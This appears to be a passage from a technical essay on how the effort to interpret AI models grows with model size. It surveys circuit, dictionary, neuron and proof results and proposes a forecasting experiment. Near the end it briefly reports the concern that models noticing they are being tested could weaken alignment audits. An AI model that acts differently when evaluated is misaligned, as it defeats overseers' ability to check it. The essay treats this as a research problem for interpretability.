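They also checked whether people could understand the circuits. They chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day per circuit removing leftover nodes and testing their account of what each part does. In the cleanest circuit, which closes a string with the right quotation mark, the four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

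The others would be much harder to find without knowing the task in advance. The channels that track how deeply lists are nested have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. The channels that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 such edges. The number of edges in a finished circuit therefore understates the work of finding it, because someone who doesn't know the task also has to sort through all the edges outside the circuit.

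Widening sparse models improves both their predictions and their circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If that ratio held for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, training a sparse equivalent would take 10^28 to 10^29 operations. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models, and suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3.

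Researchers have tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed one channel in the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote" and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but they show only that the two models share some features, not that they have the same circuit.

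In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test whether single weights can be interpreted without first choosing a task. They delete one weight, find where in a text the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. One weight, for example, matters mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half the text.

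| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | Weights with a reliable rule, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover nonzero weights in MLP blocks. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times as many weights with a reliable rule. In Pythia, 12% of the weights seemed to have an explanation, but almost none of those explanations held on new text, so the test needs to include new text.

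In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects have a reliable rule. These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and most nonzero weights have no rule. Even if every nonzero weight had one, the list of rules would grow in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, with a scaling exponent of 1.

### Circuits in ordinary models of different sizes

Bayat Makou and colleagues come closest to measuring a growth curve for ordinary models. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task. The model sees five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The table gives the average share of the model's edges that the circuits contain, and the number of edges calculated from that share. Divergence is how far a circuit's predictions are from the model's, with 0 being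 a perfect match. It was measured on the circuits used to choose each model's threshold.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Possible edges | Share kept | Edges kept | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.48 |
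| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.50 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of edges in the circuit rises 5.5-fold. The number of possible edges rises 61-fold, so the share of edges in the circuit falls 11-fold. This fall can make circuits look as if they are becoming more compact, even though they contain more edges.

The number of possible edges is a poor measure of model size. Each head or MLP block can read from every component in earlier layers, so this number is roughly half the square of the number of components. The 70M model has 54 components and the 1.4B model has 408. Making the layers wider adds parameters but no edges, so the 1B model can have more parameters than the 410M model but far fewer possible edges.

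A line from the smallest model to the largest gives a scaling exponent of about 0.57 for circuit size against parameters. At that rate, the effort needed to explain a given task would grow more slowly than the model. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate ACDC threshold for each model, and moving to the next threshold up or down changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of possible edges, and their thresholds are one step apart. With the 410M model's stricter threshold, the 1.4B model's circuit would probably have between 4,500 and 6,800 edges, making it larger than the 410M model's circuit instead of smaller.

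In the two pairs of models that share a threshold, circuit size grows with an exponent of about 0.3 (from 70M to 1B) and about 0.2 (from 160M to 1.4B). But in each pair the divergence roughly doubles from the smaller model to the larger, probably because ACDC applies the same threshold to many more removals in the larger model and the small changes add up. To hold the divergence fixed, ACDC would have to keep more edges in the larger models, so the true exponents are probably higher, though we can't tell from these data by how much.

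The task is also easy. Every model from 160M upwards gets at least 92.9% of the sequences right, so the larger ones have little room to improve. The curve therefore shows how the circuit for an easy task changes as a model grows. It gives little evidence about tasks that only a large model can do, which may need much larger circuits from the start.

Larger models also have more circuits that work equally well. Two runs of ACDC on the same kind of input share about 89% of their edges in the 70M model, but only about 56% in the 1.4B model. Bayat Makou and colleagues split the inputs by how common the words are and found somewhat different circuits for each group. But a circuit made of the edges shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the performance in every model above 70M. In practice, it helps to run the extraction several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs. That takes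 a lot of computation, since the full extraction process for this one task took about 736 GPU-hours.

### Whether larger models are harder

Many researchers expect circuits to become harder to study as models grow. In an early test in 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that the standard techniques still worked at that size, but that Lieberum and colleagues only partly understood what the components they found were doing. Finding the parts of a circuit and understanding them are separate tasks, and an edge count measures only the work of finding them.

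Attribution graphs are the main method for larger models. Researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a block's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. They then trace how the transcoder's features affect each other on a single prompt. Each edge links two features, so edge counts aren't comparable with any of the counts above. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Attribution graphs are cleaner, but only because each covers a single prompt, and the connections between features over all prompts are noisy. The graphs also don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

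The replacement score is the share of the input's influence on the output that passes through features instead of error terms. It was 0.61 for the 18-layer model mentioned earlier. At that score, much of the computation is missing from the graph, which can make its edge count look small.

Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention layers matters more than its size. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own keys and values. These determine which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, which the Qwen2.5 models and most current frontier models use, several heads share one set. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with those whose removal did the most damage, and counted how many it took to cut the model's performance by 80%. The facts column below covers only facts that every model in the family can recall.

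| Model | Names task | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts differ much more between families than they do with size within a family, and within Pythia they don't rise steadily with size. This is good evidence against plotting models of different designs on one curve. Pythia-160M can't do the repeated-sequence task at all, so its count there means little. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight heads, not one.

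The Qwen2.5 results are weak evidence that circuits in large models are small, because the number of heads that must be removed to break a behaviour is not the number needed to produce it. A chain of 100 steps breaks when one step fails, but explaining it still means explaining all 100. Conversely, a simple mechanism with 20 backup copies takes many removals to break. The results show that these models have bottlenecks, which may be useful for monitoring them, but not that the rest of the circuit is small.

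Another reason for caution is that the bottleneck in both larger Qwen2.5 models is in the first attention layer, both for the names task and for facts. That layer may do general work that almost any task needs, in which case removing part of it reveals little about how the model recalls a fact. Removing one shared set of keys and values also affects every head that uses it, seven in the 7B model. The model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method as well as attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped attention would take matched models trained with and without it.

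### Changing the unit of description

If heads, neurons and dictionary features are all poor units, the number of edges in a circuit may partly reflect a bad choice of parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the parts from the weights. Its method, parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which detects a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. Training favours subcomponents that add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed on any given input.

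Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They ended up with about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token position. A single subcomponent often spans several attention heads, so a mechanism that involves many heads can consist of only a few subcomponents.

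Using subcomponents reduces the work of explaining each input but doesn't shorten the full description. Each subcomponent takes between about 1,500 and 3,800 numbers to write down, so all 10,000 take between 15 and 38 million, about as many as the weights they describe. The 205 subcomponents needed for one token take less than 3% of that number of weights.

The figure of 205 also depends on how much error is acceptable. If the model runs on only the subcomponents judged necessary, it predicts text as well as the original did after about 12% of its training. With all the subcomponents switched on, it predicts as well as the original did after 82% of its training.

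The method tests the discarded pieces in many combinations, because two pieces that cancel each other out can look unnecessary when removed together, even though removing either one alone would change the answer. Training therefore includes a search for the combination whose removal does the most harm. The resulting circuits hold up fairly well against 20 steps of this search, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original model, but fail badly at 160 steps, where the divergence reaches 25. A proof would have to cover every combination, so these circuits are still far from meeting that standard. They also come from one model, so they provide only one data point on how circuit size grows with model size.

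Other researchers have gone back to individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If so, circuit tracing has much less need for a separate dictionary, and working without one avoids its reconstruction error.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts really respond to one concept and its offshoots. For example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but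 now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

For Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, the estimate is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that another 7% or so have two related jobs and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from a preliminary audit. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, and at least part of the difference reflects different models and tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

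If Cammarata is right, the work of labelling a model's parts grows much more slowly than the dictionary curves suggest, and no dictionary has to grow faster than the model. The number of neurons in a layer grows with its width, and the number of weights with the square of its width. With a fixed number of layers, neurons therefore grow as the square root of the parameter count, an exponent of 0.5. If depth grows in proportion to width, the exponent is about 0.67. But labelling a neuron "pointed shapes" doesn't explain what the network does with that information. The connections between neurons are the weights, and their number still grows with an exponent of 1. A proof would also have to bound the low activations and rare side meanings that a main label can ignore.

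### One task and the whole model

All these circuit sizes are for one task or one prompt, but a claim that a model never does something covers all of its behaviour. Broadening the claim tends to enlarge the circuit. For example, the verifier-certified circuits for handwritten digits grew when the range of inputs widened. Gao and colleagues think that understanding a frontier model on everything it was trained on would take too many resources to be practical. They suggest concentrating on narrow but important areas such as deception or refusal, though they expect even those circuits to be very large and people to need automated tools to interpret them.

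Adding up the sizes of the circuits for separate tasks would overstate the total, because the circuits share parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for two different tasks had about 78% of their attention heads in common. If circuits overlapped only by chance, with each task in Pythia-1.4B using a random 2.8% of the edges, 25 tasks would cover about half of the edges and 100 tasks would cover 94%. Greater sharing slows this growth, but it also means the same edge may do different things in different tasks, so one explanation per edge may not be enough.

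The combined circuit can't have more edges than the network, but the number of edges doesn't limit the work of explaining it. Suppose the average circuit grows with an exponent of 0.3, and the number of separate behaviours grows with an exponent of b. If researchers have to work out each circuit on its own, the total work grows with an exponent of 0.3 + b. Training compute grows with an exponent of 2, so the work grows more slowly than compute if b is 0.5 and faster if b is 2. A larger model could therefore have a small, clean circuit for every task anyone checks and still be far harder to explain as a whole.

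Nobody has measured b, and it isn't clear that anyone can. Counting behaviours requires deciding when two of them are different, and comparing circuits doesn't settle that. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for copying common and rare words, but edges that seemed specific to one group helped almost as much with the others, so the model was probably doing the same thing each time. Counting every distinct circuit as a separate behaviour would have split that one behaviour into several, and into more in the larger models. Without a better definition of a behaviour, we can't plot the total number of behaviours against model size.

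## How to test whether an extrapolation from small models can be trusted

Some tests of an extrapolated curve require only the published data and a calculator, while others require training a larger model to check the forecast.

### Rival curves through the same data

The easiest test is to fit a different formula to the same data and see how much the answer changes. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor of 18.6% to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A power law with no floor and an exponent of about 0.08 can pass through the same values at 16,000 and 1 million entries.

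| Dictionary width | Unexplained variance, curve with floor | Unexplained variance, plain power law |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| 131,000 | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| 1 million | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| 16.8 million | 20.0% | 17.4% |
| 1 billion | 19.0% | 12.3% |

Between the two shared points, the curves differ by about one percentage point, and undertraining could have added at least that much error to the widest dictionary. At a billion entries, they differ by almost seven points. The power law predicts that a dictionary of about 12 billion entries would reach 10% error, while the other curve never falls that low. A fully trained dictionary with 16.8 million entries would help decide between the curves, because they are 2.6 points apart at that size.

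The exponent of 0.08 is so much lower than the 0.317 in the original fit because a floor flattens the line. Zaher and colleagues give a formula for the size of this effect. If B is the floor and R is the removable error at each width, then

apparent exponent = true exponent − ln[(1 + B/R_wide) / (1 + B/R_narrow)] / ln(wide/narrow).

For the Gemma curve, R is 12.5% at the narrow width and 3.3% at the wide one, which gives a correction of 0.233. Ignoring the floor therefore lowers the apparent exponent from 0.317 to 0.084, a drop of nearly three quarters.

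Measurements at only two widths can't show whether the error has a floor. The formula has three unknowns (the floor, the exponent and the constant in front), so any floor below the lower measurement gives a curve that passes exactly through both points. For the two Gemma values, floors of 0%, 10% and 21% all fit perfectly, with exponents of 0.08, 0.14 and 0.57. Extrapolated to a billion entries, these curves give errors of 12%, 15% and 21%. Measuring at several sparsity levels doesn't solve the problem, because each level has its own floor. Zaher and colleagues had measurements at only two widths for 62 of the 68 layers they studied.

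At five of the other six layers, the formula with a floor scored better than three alternatives on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. One of the alternatives, a sum of two power laws, has no floor, but if its second term falls slowly enough, that term looks just like a constant over any range that is practical to measure.

Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues also discarded measurements that didn't suit this kind of formula, such as widths where the error rose or where its decline sped up. This removed only 9% of the measurements, but most of those were at the two greatest widths. The dictionaries at those widths were probably undertrained, so the rule is defensible. It still removes data from the end of the curve that matters most for extrapolation, and it would remove a real acceleration in the error's decline along with the training failures.

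A close fit to the known data is, by itself, weak evidence that an extrapolation can be trusted. Among Zaher and colleagues' formulas based only on depth, the more flexible ones fitted the known layers better, but a fourth-degree curve did badly on withheld blocks of layers.

### Measured range against distance

The next step is to compare the range of sizes people have measured with the distance they want to extrapolate. The table gives both in orders of magnitude. The target is a trillion parameters, except in the dictionary-width row, where it is 30 billion entries, the earlier upper estimate of how many features a trillion-parameter model could compute.

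| Cost | Sizes measured | Measured range | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs (largest-number task) | 8,300 to 12,600 parameters | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| Estimates, trained networks | 10 to 32 parameters | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Estimates, random networks | 130,000 to 17 million parameters | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Dictionary width, one Gemma layer | 16,000 to 1 million entries | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Dictionaries, larger subject models | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.7 | 2.1 |
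| Circuits (Pythia copying task) | 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 1.3 | 2.9 |

In every row the distance is more than twice the measured range. This magnifies small errors. Suppose a straight line on log-log axes runs through the smallest and largest measurements, and one is too high by a factor of f while the other is too low by the same factor. The forecast is then wrong by a factor of

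f^(1 + 2 × distance/range).

For circuits, moving the pruning threshold by one step changes the count by a factor of two or three. If that factor is two, the forecast at a trillion parameters could be wrong by a factor of about 40. Measuring models of intermediate sizes reduces this error if the measurement errors are independent, but not if they grow or shrink steadily with size.

Proofs cover the narrowest range of model sizes, but random error isn't the main problem in extrapolating from them. The number of operations the cubic program would need for a much larger vocabulary is fairly certain, because it follows a known formula. Whether the weakening guarantee would still be useful is much less certain. We also can't learn how errors build up over a hundred layers from data on one-layer transformers, however much we collect.

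For mechanistic estimates, the row for trained networks covers only the AlgZoo networks that ARC has explained at least roughly. The row for random networks covers a much wider range of sizes, but the best method changes within that range. Frontier models also aren't random, so extending this row to a trillion parameters would leave out the structure that training adds.

The distance is shortest for dictionaries on larger subject models, and that row is also the easiest to improve. Measuring all the dictionaries already released for Gemma 3 in the same way would widen the range to two orders of magnitude and reduce the distance to 1.6.

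### What else changed along the curve

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and anyone who fits a curve through them by size alone attributes the effects of all those differences to size. For example, the number of attention heads Venkatesh had to remove to break a behaviour depended more on the attention design than on the model's size.

Even a component that stays the same at every model size can distort an extrapolation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes language models with a module that passes most of each prediction through a list of concepts. The list includes 33,732 named concepts at every model size, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in one with 8 billion parameters. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that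 disappears as they grow, which makes improvement with size look faster than it is. For one of the two model types, prediction error fell with compute at an exponent of 0.072 with the module and 0.053 without it, and Madsen and colleagues think the small models' disadvantage is the likely reason.

The stage of training also matters. One of their measures is how much information the named concepts share with the unnamed ones that the model learns for itself. It fell by a factor of 3 to 10 during the last phase of training, when the learning rate drops to zero and the model has to rely on its own concept predictions. A curve that mixed finished small models with unfinished large ones would therefore make larger models look harder to interpret, even if size had no effect.

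The choice of tasks and inputs affects circuit size. In the Pythia copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted with rare words were consistently larger than those extracted with common ones, although the model seemed to be doing the same computation. Someone who used rarer words for the larger models, perhaps to keep the task challenging, would therefore find extra growth in circuit size caused by the words rather than by the size of the model.

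Easy tasks cause the opposite problem, because they leave out the abilities that make large models worth worrying about. Two curves would be better, one for a fixed set of easy tasks and one for tasks at the limit of each model's ability.

Finally, the accuracy standard has to mean the same thing at every size, which it didn't in the Pythia experiments. The method of calculation can matter just as much, though not for every conclusion. Madsen and colleagues calculated the prediction error of one set of models in four ways. The error floor ranged from 1.9 to 3.4, and the exponent for how fast the error falls ranged from 0.039 to 0.071. But the exponent for the best model size at a given amount of compute stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

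A practical way to check for these problems is to keep model size fixed and vary the suspected factor. If the cost changes nearly as much as it did across the whole range of sizes, the curve can't be trusted to show the effect of size. The Pythia circuits come close to failing this test. Changing the threshold by one step can triple the number of edges, while the number grows only 5.5-fold across the whole range of sizes.

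### Forecasts checked against a larger model

The most convincing evidence for a curve is a correct forecast for a model that wasn't used to fit it. In interpretability research, the August 2026 study by Madsen and colleagues has come closest to this. They trained a series of small models with the concept module, fitted curves to four measures of interpretability, and compared the curves' forecasts with results from Steerling-8B, their 8-billion-parameter model.

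Concept loss measures how badly the module predicts which named concepts appear in a passage. Independence loss measures the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Concept contribution is the share of the output that comes through the module rather than bypassing it. Alignment is another language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its name. The two losses should be low, and contribution and alignment should be high. One set of fits used only training compute, and the other used parameter count and training token count as separate variables.

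| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The two forecasts for independence loss were wrong in opposite directions. Madsen and colleagues report that three of the four forecasts were close and that the fourth, for independence loss, was wrong in the favourable direction, but this is true only of the forecast from compute. The real value was two and a half times as high as the other forecast, an unfavourable error, even though that forecast's fit had matched the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation between them compared with 75% for the fit from compute.

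The small models with the concept module had target budgets from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a range of 1.5 orders of magnitude, although Madsen and colleagues describe their experiments as covering three. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, a respectable 2.4 orders beyond the largest of those budgets. Most of this increase was in training data, because the largest backbone in the small-scale experiments already had about 5 billion parameters. The result is therefore better evidence about training longer than about making models bigger.

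Some of the forecasts were also easy to get right. Concept loss averages over all 33,732 named concepts, and very few of them apply to any one passage. If ten applied to each passage and all were equally common, a model that always predicted this average rate would score about 0.0027, so forecasting 0.002 correctly is not much of an achievement. The other measures also need a simple baseline, such as forecasting that Steerling-8B would score the same as the largest small model, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

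For independence loss, the curve was so uncertain that few results could have contradicted it. The 90% interval for the value the loss would approach with unlimited compute ran from 0 to 3.7.

Besides being larger, Steerling-8B also differed from the small models in its training data, which included synthetic text, code and academic papers, and in its schedule for hiding the words it had to predict. Independence loss rose to about 2.7 late in its main training run. Madsen and colleagues then changed the training recipe, partly to reduce that loss, and trained on another 150 billion tokens. The value of 1.55 was measured after this change, so the comparison tests the curve and the new recipe together. Madsen and colleagues also don't describe committing to a forecast before training the large model.

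The same project shows what small-scale tests can miss. In a trial on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the hiding schedule looked very slightly better than the alternative. In the full run, it hid so much text in the later stages that the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. The small trials also didn't reveal the problem of overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. And although the interpretability measures mostly looked good, roughly a third of the concepts failed to activate when the researchers tried to steer the pretrained model with them.

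A curve that levels off at a floor predicted that Steerling-8B would have a prediction error of 2.61. A straight line on log-log axes predicted about 2.25, and the actual value was 2.72. The curve was much closer even though its floor was almost unknown, with a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 2.5. People can therefore make a fair forecast a few orders of magnitude ahead without knowing the floor. But they can't use the same curve to say which errors are too low to reach on any budget, because that depends entirely on the floor.

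Forecasts for dictionaries have so far been more limited. Engels and colleagues multiplied a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single number and found that the result predicted a larger dictionary's errors well, though less so as the gap in width grew. They suggest using small dictionaries to forecast how new designs will scale. But finding the right multiplier requires a trained large dictionary, so the method can forecast which tokens will be difficult but not the overall error. Zaher and colleagues predicted exponents for layers they had left out and for a second Gemma model. This is a real test of whether their method predicts differences between layers, but it doesn't test predictions for greater widths.

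The GPT-4 curve would have had a proper test if Gao and colleagues had been able to finish training their 16-million-entry dictionary.

### When the methods or the models change

A curve can pass all these tests and still fail because the conditions behind it change. In 2026 this happened to the trend in pretraining loss, one of the best-measured trends in AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text before any further training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models.

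The loss fell very unevenly. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Anyone who extended the trend at the end of 2025 would have forecast a loss close to 0.9 for 2026 and would have been wrong within a year.

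Part of the bend may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more sudden. The set of unseen text is also small. thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects such an artefact, but thezvi doubts it. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

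Other trends have changed slope too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes by fitting several kinds of curve to past data and comparing how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. This method is good but needs a long series of data, and five Pythia models are too few to distinguish a change in slope from noise.

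These trends are measured over time, so they mix the effects of scale and new methods. A scaling law for a fixed training recipe can remain accurate even when the trend over time changes because developers have moved to a better recipe. Curves of explanation cost have the same problem, because both the explanation tools and the models being explained can change.

Better tools lower the cost curve. The "mean+diff" trick, for example, doubled one of Gross and colleagues' guarantees without making the proof noticeably longer. Developers can also lower the curve by training models that are easier to explain, as Madsen and colleagues did. An improvement that reduces cost by the same factor at every size leaves the curve's exponent unchanged. If a method's exponent is too high, only improvements that save more on larger models, and so lower the exponent, can bring it under the threshold set by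 training compute.

New abilities can make a large model harder to explain than an extrapolation from small models predicts. A model that learns to plan, or to notice that someone is testing it, has mechanisms that smaller models lack, and a curve fitted to the smaller models can't include the cost of explaining them. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being evaluated or trained. Better pretraining can have a similar effect without any increase in size. If a new training method gets much more ability out of the same number of parameters, the model may also contain more features and circuits, which could raise the cost of explaining it. Plotting cost against pretraining loss as well as size would help to reveal this.

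Researchers can separate the effect of model size from the effect of better tools by using each tool on both models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 2024 tool explains a small model at a cost of 100 and a model ten times larger at a cost of 1,000, while a 2026 tool explains the larger model at a cost of 300. Comparing the 2024 result for the small model with the 2026 result for the larger one gives an exponent of about 0.5, but the exponent for the 2024 tool alone is 1. The exponent for the 2026 tool is unknown until someone also uses it on the small model.

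### An experiment that would earn trust

Dictionaries are the best place to start, because researchers can already build them for large models. The test should use a family of models trained for the purpose, with the same architecture, the same data and 20 training tokens per parameter. Researchers would fit the curve to models of five sizes, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with three separately trained models at each size to measure the noise. They would use models with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters only to test the forecast. The forecast would then have to hold over two orders of magnitude, the same as the range used to fit the curve. A model with a trillion parameters would still be one order of magnitude larger than the largest model tested.

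The test would compare models by the number of live dictionary entries needed to explain 70% of the variance in activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through each model, with 64 entries active per token. Experimenters would first remove the dominant direction, then train every dictionary until its error stopped falling. They would use at least five dictionary widths per model, spread widely enough to show whether the error has a floor.

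Before training any dictionary for the two largest models, the researchers would publish the formula, the rules for discarding data and a predicted range for each answer. Each range has to be narrow enough to distinguish between plausible growth rates. Suppose the billion-parameter model needs a dictionary with a million entries. The 100-billion-parameter model would need 10 million entries if dictionary width grows as the square root of model size, and 100 million if it grows in proportion to model size. Under the pairwise plan for proofs, square-root growth would give a proof exponent of 2 and proportional growth an exponent of 3. A forecast accurate to within a factor of three could distinguish the two cases.

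The experiment would be possible but would take a lot of compute. If the layer is 10,000 wide and the number of training tokens grows as it did for GPT-4, training a dictionary with 100 million entries would take about a fifth of the compute used to train the 100-billion-parameter model.

The curve would fail if the measured width for either large model fell outside the published range, or if the error levelled off above 30%, so that no width was enough. The experimenters should count the second case as a wrong forecast, not as missing data. If a plain power law or another simple formula did equally well, the result would support the forecast but not the formula used to make it.

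Testing an extrapolation about proofs would need a smaller version of the same experiment. Researchers could train transformers with MLP blocks to find the largest of several numbers, using one to eight layers and 10,000 to 10 million parameters. One program would have to produce all the proofs, with a bound tightness of at least 0.9. The researchers would fit the curve to models with up to four layers and publish a forecast for eight. If the program's proofs for the eight-layer models were nearly as long as brute-force proofs, or if it couldn't reach the required tightness, the extrapolation would have failed, even if it fitted the shallower models well.
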